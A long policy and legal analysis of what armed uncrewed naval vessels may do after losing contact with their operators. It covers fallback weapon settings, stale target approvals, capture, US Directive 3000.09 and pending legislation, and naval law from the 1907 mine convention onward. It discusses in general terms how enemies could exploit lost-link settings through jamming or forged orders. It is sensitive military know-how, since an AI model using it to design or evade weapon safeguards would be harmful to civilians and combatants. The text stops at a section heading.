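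The vessel can also continue its mission. At a trade show in 2026, Brian Fitzpatrick of BlackSea, which has delivered 300 of its earlier GARC boats to the US Navy, said that if the company's new Chaser boat loses communications, "it can continue to its mission depending on what the mission is". The Daily Caller News Foundation, in *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves* (2026), took this to mean that the mission might include an attack. The Chasers on show carried a mock 30 mm cannon and Hellfire launcher, but Fitzpatrick's words would apply equally to surveillance. He added that BlackSea was not building killer robots.

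An enemy who discovers any of these settings can exploit it. If boats turn back when they lose contact, a jammer can keep them away from a harbour without sinking any. If they stop, the jammer can hold them in place for a gunboat to attack. The worst setting is one that gives a boat permission to fire when its link fails, because the enemy can then choose when and where to cut the link, perhaps beside a neutral ship. Navies therefore have good reason to keep their settings secret.

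### What the weapons may do

The weapon settings run from the most restrictive to the least.

| Setting | What the vessel may do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make safe | Cut power to the launchers until someone sends a new arming order | It can't defend itself |
| Hold fire | Keep weapons ready but launch nothing | A fault or an intruder could still set one off |
| Finish an engagement under way | Carry out a firing order it has already received | The operator may be trying to cancel |
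| Attack pre-authorised targets | Attack a target or group that a human approved before contact was lost | The approval may be out of date |
| Defend itself | Fire at incoming missiles, aircraft or boats | It may fire at a friendly helicopter sent to find it |
| Select new targets | Choose targets within set limits | No human has judged the particular target |

American policy restricts the lower half of the table most. The last setting is delegated engagement authority.

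Even "make safe" is ambiguous, because the Pentagon's safety guide defines a safe state in two ways. The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. The main text defines it as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the situation, and counts an armed weapon as safe while the system is engaging a target. A contractor required to build a vessel that "reverts to a safe state" could lock the launchers under the first definition or leave them armed under the second.

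Finishing an engagement is difficult because the link can fail at any point in it. Once a missile has left its tube, the vessel usually has nothing more to do. The US Department of Defense recommends that firing require at least two separate messages in the right order, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it, and that the two not both come from the vessel. If the link fails after the arming message but before the firing message, the vessel has an armed missile and no order to launch it. A time limit on the arming message would let the software disarm the missile.

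The choice is harder if the order to fire has arrived but the missile hasn't launched. The guide describes a drone that loses its link just after receiving such an order, with its weapons energised and a standing instruction to fly home. If contact returns, the drone should go to "the planned or expected state". The designer still has to decide whether it fires while the link is down. Firing is easiest to defend when launch was seconds away, because the operator made the decision so recently. In the earlier example, where an operator selects a frigate at noon for a shot at 12:10, if the link were lost at 12:01, nobody could call off the shot during the remaining nine minutes.

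Some makers openly offer the least restrictive setting. Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises Scientific Systems, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company's Venom boat could guard a "geographic fence". "If anything comes in there, hit it," he said. He also argued that a product that can't work without communications is outdated, because "everybody's jamming everything". The Navy had not bought a Venom at the time of the interview. A geographic fence is simple to program, but fishing boats, tankers and hospital ships can also enter the area.

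### What the US Navy has disclosed

The Navy has not published how long its armed or armable USVs wait before they treat a link as lost, or what they do next. NAVSEA restricts the documents for its Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, the common standard for software aboard these vessels, to the Department of Defense and its contractors. The clearest public information about weapons still comes from the LUSV design, which would have left the vessel unable to fire without a remote operator's deliberate action. Without a link, such a ship would not have fired on new targets. The design text doesn't specify what the ship would have done with an order received just before the link failed.

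According to PEO USC (2024), the office that buys the Navy's uncrewed vessels, the operators' control system and the standard for onboard autonomy are separate initiatives. Both must treat a link as lost at the same point. If the operator's screen shows a loss after 30 seconds but the vessel's timer runs for five minutes, the vessel will act for four and a half minutes as if it were supervised, even though the operators know it isn't.

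### How an approval goes stale

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a ship making 20 knots, and then nobody sees the ship for 30 minutes. It may be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last position, an area of π × 10², or about 314 square nautical miles. In general the area is

*A = π*(*vt*)²

where *v* is the ship's speed and *t* the time since the last sighting. It is 35 square nautical miles after 10 minutes and about 1,257 after an hour.

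Other ships may be in that area too. In a busy strait with one ship per 100 square nautical miles, a circle of 314 square nautical miles would contain about three others on average. In open ocean with one ship per 5,000 square nautical miles, the chance of even one other ship is about 6 per cent. A ship that is hurrying somewhere probably won't have turned round, though a captain who suspects an attack has good reason to turn. If the ship has stayed within 30 degrees of its old course, the area it could be in shrinks to about 52 square nautical miles.

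The missile sets a tighter limit. In the earlier example, its seeker could find a ship within 5 kilometres of the predicted position. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers that distance in about 8 minutes, and the missile takes a minute and a half to arrive. A USV firing at the old position would therefore have to launch within six and a half minutes of the last sighting to be sure that the right ship was still in the search area.

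A vessel with its own radar may track a frigate without a break for an hour after losing contact with the operator, so losing the link does not by itself make the target's position stale. A remote magazine usually loses its target data along with the link, so its approvals would expire within minutes, whatever its settings.

A vessel that has lost contact can't receive a change of plan from its commander, even if it tracks its target perfectly. A ceasefire may have begun, the frigate may have surrendered, or it may have stopped to pick up survivors. By then the commander may have a legal duty to cancel the attack, but has no way to do it.

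### Limits on time, area and signature

The US Department of Defense advises that if a target is approved before communications fail, the approval should expire after a time suited to the mission. It doesn't specify a time, and no single limit would work, because six minutes may be too long for a speedboat in a harbour mouth and an hour may be too short for a damaged ship that is barely moving.

The vessel also needs a clock the enemy can't tamper with. If it takes the time from satellite navigation, an enemy who fakes that signal could turn the clock back and make an expired approval appear valid. An independent clock aboard the vessel would avoid this, and even a cheap one drifts by only seconds a day.

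A limit on area keeps the vessel from chasing a target into a shipping lane. A limit on signature requires the contact to match features of the approved target, such as its length, the radar it is using or its shape in infrared. An approval might cover a particular frigate until 12:25, inside a square 6 nautical miles on each side, and only if the contact is 120 to 140 metres long and using a particular fire-control radar.

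In the busy strait, that square would contain about 0.36 other ships on average instead of three. If the signature test wrongly accepts one ship in a hundred, the chance that some other ship passes it is about one in 280. This estimate is optimistic, because similar ships tend to pass the same test. Sister ships have the same length and radar, and many warships carry the same navigation radars as merchant ships. An enemy could also switch off the radar to avoid a match. None of these limits helps if the operator identified the wrong ship.

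A navy can also reduce the vessel's permissions the longer it is out of contact. For the first ten minutes, the vessel might still attack the approved frigate. After that it would hold fire and head for a rendezvous, and after a day it would cut power to the launchers.

### When another ship takes over

In a planned handover, the current operator keeps control of the vessel until the new operator confirms that they have all the necessary data, then tells them to take over. The US Department of Defense recommends this procedure, which requires both operators to be available, so that one operator is always in control.

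If the destroyer controlling an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is sunk, it can't confirm a transfer of control, so the USV could carry a list of successors and accept the next ship on it once a timer runs out. However, the destroyer may only have been jammed, and could start giving orders again ten minutes later. The International Maritime Organization's voluntary code requires that no two locations control a ship at the same time. One way to meet that rule is to number each period of control. If the destroyer commands under number 7 and its successor under number 8, the USV refuses any order marked 7 once the successor takes over.

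The new controller may not know why the old one approved a target. The cautious rule is to cancel every outstanding approval at the handover and have the new controller approve the targets again. Reapproval takes time during a battle in which the group has just lost a destroyer. A commander who expected such losses might prefer to name a successor in advance and let approvals pass to that officer with their original expiry times.

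### When contact returns

Messages can pile up in a relay during an outage. An order to fire sent at 12:10 might arrive at 12:50, when its target is gone, or a cancellation might arrive after the order it was meant to stop. The US Department of Defense advises designers to consider limiting how many undelivered messages a system keeps and how long they stay valid.

The vessel also has to check who is contacting it. An enemy who has captured a control station may have genuine keys, in which case a correct code is only weak evidence that the sender is authorised. For cargo ships, the International Maritime Organization recommends a separate way to cut off a compromised control centre, after which the ship goes into a fallback state or another location takes over. On an armed vessel, someone would also have to cancel the keys that centre held.

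Even an order to hold fire needs a code that is hard to copy, because an enemy who learned to forge the order could disarm the vessel just before attacking it. A false order to hold fire kills nobody directly, and accepting weaker proof for it than for an order to fire would let any friendly ship stop a vessel that was about to make a mistake. But weaker proof would also make the order easier for an enemy to forge.

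The Pentagon guide treats an uncrewed system, including one that has been out of contact, as unsafe until someone verifies that it is safe. After an hour without contact, the operator would want to know the vessel's position, how many missiles remain, which are armed, and whether anyone has been aboard.

### Boarding and capture

Foreign navies have seized uncrewed craft, although the known American cases involved unarmed ones. In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat picked up a US Navy underwater glider off the Philippines, within sight of its mother ship. China returned it five days later. On 29 August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing a Saildrone Explorer, a small surveillance USV, in the Persian Gulf and released it after an American patrol ship and helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian warship took two more in the Red Sea and held them overnight. American officials said both craft came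 back without their cameras.

The American owners knew about these seizures and could send ships, but a vessel that has been silent for a day may be out of reach before its owners know it is missing. In September 2022, days after the failed attack on Sevastopol, a Ukrainian explosive boat washed up nearby, and Russia was able to examine its sensors and antenna closely. It may well have been one of the boats that lost Starlink. In 2025 Turkish fishermen towed in what appeared to be a Ukrainian Magura near Trabzon.

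Civilians can find American weapons too. CBS News' *Fishing boat reels in large U.S. military drone off Florida coast* (2026) describes a photograph of one lying beside a table of fish. Greenbaum's *A Mysterious Military Drone Was Recovered By A Fishing Charter* (2026) reports that it was a LUCAS attack drone that had gone missing days earlier in an Air Force test.

The legal position of a captured USV is partly unsettled. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* lists questions that affect how the Navy's surface drones are treated, including whether they are legally ships or vessels. For a commander, the immediate danger is that the captor gets missiles, cryptographic keys and software containing the settings the navy wanted to hide.

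The cheapest protection is to erase the vessel's cryptographic keys when a sensor detects someone opening a hatch or cutting a cable. The vessel could then disable its launchers and wipe its targeting software. If the intruder turns out to be a lost fisherman, the navy would have to tow home an unusable vessel, but would not have lost it. Letting the vessel shoot at boarders would mean letting software choose people as targets, and those people might be rescuers.

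Scuttling, or deliberately sinking the ship, is permanent, so a simple timer would be a poor trigger. A rule to scuttle after half an hour without contact could have sunk two dozen Navy boats during the Starlink outage of August 2025. Requiring signs of boarding as well would be safer, but the ship might sink with the boarders on it. Location also matters, because divers can recover missiles from a wreck in 40 metres of water. The US Department of Defense recommends planning points along the route where a system could destroy or disable itself. It also recommends warning the operator first, which a vessel without a link cannot do.

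The navy can instead send an aircraft or another ship to sink the vessel. In September 2009 an American fighter shot down a Reaper drone that had stopped responding over Afghanistan, before it could leave the country's airspace. With a ship, this approach would keep the decision to sink it with a human, provided that the navy could find the ship before the enemy did.

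## What do United States rules require when contact is lost?

The clearest US rule on what an armed uncrewed platform may do after losing contact dates from 2012, but the current policy no longer contains it. A commander now has to combine several more general rules on approval, time limits and supervision to determine what an uncrewed ship may fire at when contact is lost.

### The clause of 2012

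The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive allowed them on uncrewed platforms provided that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not by themselves select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

Because the rule covered "degraded" links as well as lost ones, it also applied when jamming had stopped the video but still let orders through. It was a rule about design, so a promise to switch the weapon off in time would not have satisfied it.

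The clause left two large gaps. It prohibited attacks only on new targets, so a USV could still fire at a pre-authorised target, and the clause itself set no expiry for that approval. It also applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. If senior officials had approved a weapon as autonomous, the clause did not stop it from choosing targets after the link failed.

The rule was also less absolute than its "must" suggests. It appeared in a list of uses that did not need special approval from three senior officials. Another paragraph required that approval for any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon outside the list. On a plain reading, a navy could therefore have let its USVs pick new targets after losing contact, but only if those officials approved.

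### What the 2023 version kept

The clause is not in the version that the Department of Defense issued in January 2023. Paragraph 1.2.d(1) keeps part of the clause's effect by exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

A USV might wait for its operator to select targets while the link works, but select its own after ten minutes without contact. Because the USV selects its own targets in the second case, that setting is an autonomous mode, and the whole weapon needs senior review however rarely the Navy expects to use it. The outcome is much the same as under the 2012 text.

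The difference is the word "intended". The 2012 rules specifically required designers to prevent a weapon that had lost contact from choosing new targets. If a software fault now makes a USV attack a new target after its link drops, that isn't an intended mode, so only the general rules on failure apply. Those rules require weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure, so engineers still have to design for a lost link.

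But unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 glossary defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". So the Navy doesn't have to make its uncrewed ships hold fire every time a link is lost.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The change does seem minor for someone who wants an autonomous mode, because the route through senior review already existed, but the old clause was a clearer instruction for an engineer who never meant to build one.

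The 2023 version also restricts how commanders may use settings already in the software. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior review without first getting approval. A commander who switched on an unapproved mode so that a USV could choose targets after losing contact would break this rule. A weapon also needs a new review if the enemy countermeasures it will face differ so much from those in the original review that the approval no longer covers it. Heavy jamming could make a new review necessary.

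In cases of urgent military need, the officials who conduct the review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The waiver paragraph in the 2023 version drops that restriction, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, reproduces legislative text that would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of these waivers.

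### When the limits run out

Paragraph 1.2.a covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that do not need senior review. A weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

A vessel without a link can't obtain anything from an operator, so it has to stop. The 2012 version was a little weaker. It mentioned only the timeframe, and it required the weapon to "seek" operator input, which a vessel that called an operator and got no reply could arguably claim to have done. But testing and training in 2012 were meant to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while in 2023 they only have to give "sufficient confidence" that they will.

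How much this duty restrains a USV depends on the limits the commander sets. Under the approval described earlier, which covers one frigate until 12:25 inside a square 6 nautical miles on each side, the vessel has to end the attack at 12:25, or sooner if the frigate leaves the square. If the commander had approved an attack anywhere in the patrol area for a week, the vessel could pursue the frigate for a week without hearing from anyone. The directive sets no maximum time or area. Losing the link ends an engagement only if the commander has made contact with the operator one of the limits.

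The glossary doesn't define "engagement", so it is also unclear when one begins. If it begins at launch, the duty means little for most missiles, because nobody can recall them. If it begins when the operator selects the target, the duty covers the whole wait before launch. The second reading makes more sense, since a rule about getting more operator input is of little use once a missile is in the air.

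An urgent-need waiver doesn't remove the duty to stop, because the waiver paragraph covers the senior review and that duty is in a different part of the directive.

### Weapons that defend the vessel

A 2023 exemption in paragraph 1.2.d(3) lets operator-supervised weapons defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets (equipment, not people) without senior review. The 2012 version had a similar exemption only for crewed platforms and installations.

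The new exemption for uncrewed vessels is broader in one respect than the one for crewed ships. A weapon on a crewed ship qualifies if it provides local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to saturate the defences. The paragraph on uncrewed vessels contains neither condition. Read literally, it would cover a gun that fires at an approaching patrol boat even when there are twenty minutes left to respond, as long as the purpose is to defend the vessel. There is no obvious reason to give an empty ship more freedom here than a crewed one, so this may just be loose drafting.

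The target can also be occupied. Helicopters and patrol boats are equipment, but they normally have people aboard. The restriction to materiel keeps the software from selecting a swimmer or a boarding party, but it doesn't protect people inside the equipment the software selects.

The exemption is only from the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, a legal review and limits on time and area. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are also supposed to require each programme to document why its weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding.

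### Can an operator supervise a weapon they can't reach?

The vessel-defence exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which the glossary defines as autonomous weapons "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. A remote operator loses that ability when the link fails.

One could argue that losing contact does not change the weapon's category, because the definition is based on design. A gun designed with a remote stop command still has that design while the radio is down.

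The rest of the definition makes this argument hard to accept. Operators must be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the same glossary lists jamming and communications degradation as causes of failure. A stop command that fails under jamming doesn't meet that standard. The exemption also depends on how the Navy intends to use the weapon. If it plans to let the gun keep firing when the link is lost, it intends to use the gun unsupervised for part of the time.

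The rules still leave some room for short gaps, because the operator has to be able to step in before *unacceptable* damage occurs, not before every shot. Suppose a gun fires only at objects approaching faster than any helicopter can fly, and the link drops for 20 seconds. The operator would probably be back in contact before the gun could do much harm to anyone it shouldn't. But in an outage of two and a half hours, like Starlink's in July 2025, a friendly jet could arrive, be mistaken for a missile and be shot down before the operator knew about it.

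The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a ruling on this. A designer who wants to stay within the exemption has roughly three choices:

- Stop the gun as soon as the link fails. This counts as supervised on any reading, but an enemy can then disarm the vessel by jamming it.
- Let the gun carry on for a fixed period, such as a minute, and then stop. This is defensible if the programme can show that little can go wrong in a minute.
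- Let the gun carry on until contact returns. I​t is difficult to call this supervised, and the safe course would be to seek senior approval for an autonomous weapon.

The last choice is legitimate under the directive. It just takes longer, and someone senior has to sign for it.

### Three cases without a link

The table shows how the 2023 rules apply to a USV that has already lost contact, assuming that the rules of engagement allow the shot and that the weapon has any approval its category requires.

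| Situation | Semi-autonomous weapon | Operator-supervised defensive weapon | Weapon approved as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved strike interrupted | May continue within the approved limits | The exemption doesn't cover it, unless the strike defends the vessel | May continue within the approved limits |
| Incoming missile | May not fire, unless an operator had already selected that missile | May fire while the operator can intervene; doubtful afterwards | May fire if the approval includes self-defence |
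| New target sighted | May not attack | Only to defend the vessel, with the same doubt | May attack if the target fits the approval |

If an operator selects a frigate at noon for a shot at 12:10 and the link fails at 12:01, both versions of the directive allow the uncrewed vessel to fire.

The rules are harder to apply if the radar loses the frigate at 12:05 and finds a similar ship at 12:08. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets, which arguably includes finding the operator's target again. But the 2023 glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is close to what the software does at 12:08. The 2012 glossary defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which the operator had made at noon. In practice, the vessel should probably hold fire unless the match is very strong.

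The missile raises a similar problem. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the selected target is the only one within reach when the seeker switches on. A seeker that searches 5 kilometres in every direction covers about 23 square nautical miles. With one other ship per 100 square nautical miles, as in the busy strait used earlier, the chance that at least one other ship is in that area is about one in five. In open ocean, with one ship per 5,000 square nautical miles, it is about one in 200. The directive gives no threshold, but the shot in open ocean is much easier to justify.

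The directive has no provision that helps an operator who changes their mind at 12:05. It includes an ethical principle that people should be able to deactivate AI systems that show "unintended behavior", but this does not cover a vessel that carries out an old but valid order, because the vessel is behaving as intended.

If a missile approaches after contact is lost, a vessel with only a semi-autonomous weapon may not fire at it unless the operator had already selected it. The operator can't meet this requirement by selecting "any missile that comes at us" in advance, because a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific target group. If the operator saw four missiles and selected all of them just before the link failed, the vessel could finish that engagement.

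For a supervised weapon, the answer depends on how long it still counts as "supervised" after its operator loses contact. A one-minute allowance would let the vessel fire during the 28-second attack described earlier, if the link had failed only moments before. If an enemy jammed the link and waited two minutes before attacking, the allowance would have expired and the vessel could not fire.

Under paragraph 1.2.d(4), autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment need neither senior review nor supervision. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. A cut-off USV could therefore be allowed to jam a missile's seeker even when it would not be allowed to launch an interceptor. Jamming doesn't always work, but jamming by mistake is far less likely to kill anyone than launching an interceptor by mistake.

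At 12:15, with the link still down, a second frigate appears. If the frigate belongs to a flotilla the operator selected at noon, the uncrewed vessel may treat it as pre-authorised. Otherwise, a semi-autonomous weapon must not attack it.

A supervised defensive weapon could fire only to defend the vessel. That would clearly cover firing on a frigate that has just launched a missile at the vessel, but not clearly one that is merely sailing closer. Since the exemption is not limited to time-critical threats, the rules of engagement would have to specify when the weapon may fire.

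A weapon approved as autonomous may attack the second frigate if the approval covers such targets. The three officials must first verify that the weapon's design took account of risks to ships that aren't targets and later, before it is fielded, that it was tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The US Navy would need this approval before it could field the rule that Andrew Loiselle described for the Venom boat, which is to hit anything that enters a fenced area. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced such an approval for any USV.

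### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Defense Department official described the policy much more simply. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official said that military policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also attributed to Directive 3000.09 the position that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

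Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "in the loop", and both set out how to get approval for a weapon that selects its own targets. This misunderstanding goes back to at least 2021, when Colonel Pelini made a similar mistake.

The official may have meant something looser, for example that a person always decides to activate the weapon. The statement may also be true in practice, if American forces have never used a weapon that picked its own targets in the circumstances the official had in mind. But the directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot. With the right approval, it allows a cut-off USV to fire at a missile or a new target that nobody had selected.

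### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The statement came while the Pentagon was supposed to be rewriting the directive. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had ordered the update by 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new version seems to have become public since. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new guidance may never be public.

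The memorandum doesn't mention lost contact, but the White House set conditions in it that are hard to reconcile for a vessel without a link. All AI that the military adopts must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that for a USV they can't reach. The AI must also be "robust", meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones its designers didn't intend. A USV that stops fighting whenever someone jams it is not very robust in that sense. The new directive will have to state which condition takes priority or leave the choice to each programme.

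Another passage requires the government to make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The passage covers AI rather than satellite links, but if a USV's targeting software needs Starlink to work, a lawyer could argue that SpaceX has that power. Moving the software onto the ship would remove the problem and also make the ship more capable of acting alone.

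People who know the policy disagree about how much to worry about its update. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, and that the current version was written to adapt to new technology.

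Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Defense Secretary on 12 June about the risks of a hurried update to the existing directive. He credited the directive with ensuring that weapons are limited to an area and "allow for termination". He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to deliberately cause an incident, for example to make an ally close its bases to American forces. A USV that becomes freer to shoot when its link fails would be a good target for such manipulation. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him.

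### The Senate's proposed rules

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put several of these rules into law. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, but it could not change the rules once they were in a statute. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The draft would also make the existing review process a legal requirement. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and is not intended to stop autonomous weapons.

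The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, has the most direct language on lost contact since the 2012 clause. It would require weapons to have fail-safes that let people take manual control when an autonomous system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed" or otherwise under attack.

Requiring manual control makes sense on a crewed ship, where a sailor can take over when the software misbehaves. On a USV, manual commands have to travel over the link that the enemy is jamming. The Navy could comply by fitting a backup link that resists jamming better. It could also program the weapon to stop when every link fails. That might be the more useful safeguard, but it isn't manual control, and Kelly's bill doesn't require it.

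The Pentagon could also avoid the bill's requirement, which applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could argue that manual control under jamming is neither practicable nor appropriate for a boat designed to work alone. The bill also would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, provided that human supervision "remains part of the operational design". Like the directive, this provision leaves unclear what is required when the supervisor loses contact. A separate U.S. Senate (2026) bill, from Kirsten Gillibrand, repeats the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon almost word for word, so it would put the same ambiguity into law.

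Kelly's testing rules might do more to address lost contact than the fail-safe clause. Before the military fielded a weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify it. An independent team would first try to make the weapon fail under conditions including jamming and "communication disruption". Operators would have to train with degraded communications, and the Pentagon would have to record when a weapon selected the wrong target, even if it never fired. The rules would depend heavily on the testing office, whose funding the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds, Liang notes.

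None of this appears to be law yet. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate tried again to bring it up on 27 July. By then the House had passed its own version, as Ioanes (2026) reported in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*. The House committee's draft was less detailed on autonomous weapons. It required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but let it decide most of the details.

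The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. In the autumn the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put such rules into the bill. In early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, a web page of the bill's documents, listed no compromise text. The committee may not have updated the page, so this is only weak evidence that no such text existed.

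## What does the law of naval warfare require when contact is lost?

No treaty on naval warfare appears to mention an armed ship that loses contact with its operators. The nearest precedent is a 1907 convention on naval mines, which sets a deadline for drifting mines to become harmless once no one controls them.

### An hour for a drifting mine

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid large numbers of contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many broke loose. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegates said these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, although China had been neutral. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII. According to the preamble in the U.S. State Department's published text, governments could not ban these mines, but the convention aimed to make peaceful navigation as safe as possible despite them.

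Article 1 forbids navies to use:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them"
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing.

An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed deadline for becoming harmless. Article 3 requires "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping. If nobody is watching the mines any longer, the navy that laid them must announce the danger zone as soon as the military situation allows.

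Formally, the convention covers very little. It applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the treaty, concludes that this condition has never strictly been met in any war since 1907. The United States ratified the treaty in 1909 (American treaty record, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, 1907), and China joined in 1917 (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*). A war between those two alone would therefore meet the condition, but neither would be bound if a country outside the treaty entered the war. The treaty also leaves out most modern mines, which react to a ship's noise or magnetic field instead of to contact.

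The rules matter more as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states treat them as law. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that experts completed in 1994, keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines and says that mines of any kind must neutralise themselves once control over them is lost.

### How far an armed ship resembles a mine

*From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, proposes extending the one-hour limit to uncrewed vessels. A vessel would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight, and an explosive boat would also have to do so after missing its target. This is a recommendation to states, so no navy has to follow it now.

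A drifting mine is dangerous because it can't distinguish a warship from a ferry and because nobody knows where it is. A USV with locked launchers may also be lost and could collide with another vessel, but it can't fire its weapons, so it is more like an abandoned ammunition ship. A USV whose software is allowed to choose new targets is much closer to the mine, though its sensors should let it rule out some ships.

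| Rule of 1907 | Closest uncrewed vessel | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting mine: harmless within an hour | One that roams and may choose new targets | Lock the launchers within a set time |
| Anchored mine: harmless once it breaks loose | One that guards a fixed area | Lock the launchers on leaving the area |
| Torpedo: harmless after missing | Explosive boat | Disarm the warhead after a miss |

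The torpedo rule fits best, because an explosive boat is itself the munition. The Newport Manual, a guide to naval law from the US Naval War College, classes the expendable explosive boats used in the Black Sea as weapons, not warships. James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, summarises its 2025 edition in *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. However, a boat that misses can turn round and try again, which a torpedo of 1907 could not, so someone would have to define when it has finally missed.

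The one-hour limit doesn't transfer well to a ship with an engine. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts one nautical mile in an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 square nautical miles. In the same hour, a USV at 20 knots could reach any point in about 1,257 square nautical miles, 400 times the area. It would travel the mine's one-mile radius in three minutes, so its launchers would have to lock by then to keep the area where it could fire as small as the mine's.

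Navies could also disagree about when the hour begins. Whoever drops a drifting mine overboard loses control of it almost at once, but a USV that keeps to its programmed limits is arguably still under control when its radio has failed, in which case the hour would never start. *From technology to law* avoids this dispute by counting from the loss of human control or contact.

Anchored mines give navies a stronger argument for letting a cut-off vessel keep its weapons active. For more than a century, the law has allowed these mines to lie unattended and explode without anyone approving each target. A USV that holds position and fires at whatever enters a fenced area, as Andrew Loiselle suggested for the Venom boat, looks rather like an anchored minefield. But if the USV is treated like a minefield, Article 3 would also apply, and the navy would have to warn shipping once it could no longer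 supervise the vessel. The enemy would learn from the warning where the USV is and that the navy has lost contact with it, so a navy would be tempted to use the delay that Article 3 allows for "military exigencies".

### Which duties apply at sea

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. The most detailed treaty rules on how to do so are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that the law specially protects it, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

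Those detailed duties cover attacks from the sea on targets ashore. For fighting at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in line with the other rules of naval war. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, this is slightly less demanding than "feasible". The treaty duty to cancel an attack is therefore explicit when a USV fires at a port, but vaguer when it fires at a frigate in open water. The San Remo Manual, which is not a treaty, fills some of the gap by requiring attackers at sea to call off an attack once excessive harm becomes apparent.

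The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so customary law binds American forces instead. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) accepts that customary law requires combatants to use force only as necessary, with distinction and proportionality. Britain, Australia and Japan have joined the protocol, so ships in one allied force could have different treaty duties. Letts (2025) notes in *Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* that the manual allows for this difference.

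The United States ratified the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects the wounded and shipwrecked at sea. After each engagement, the parties to the conflict must take all possible measures to search for survivors and collect them. An uncrewed ship that has lost contact can do almost nothing to help, so the duty falls on whatever other ships and aircraft its navy can send.

### Cancelling an attack nobody can reach

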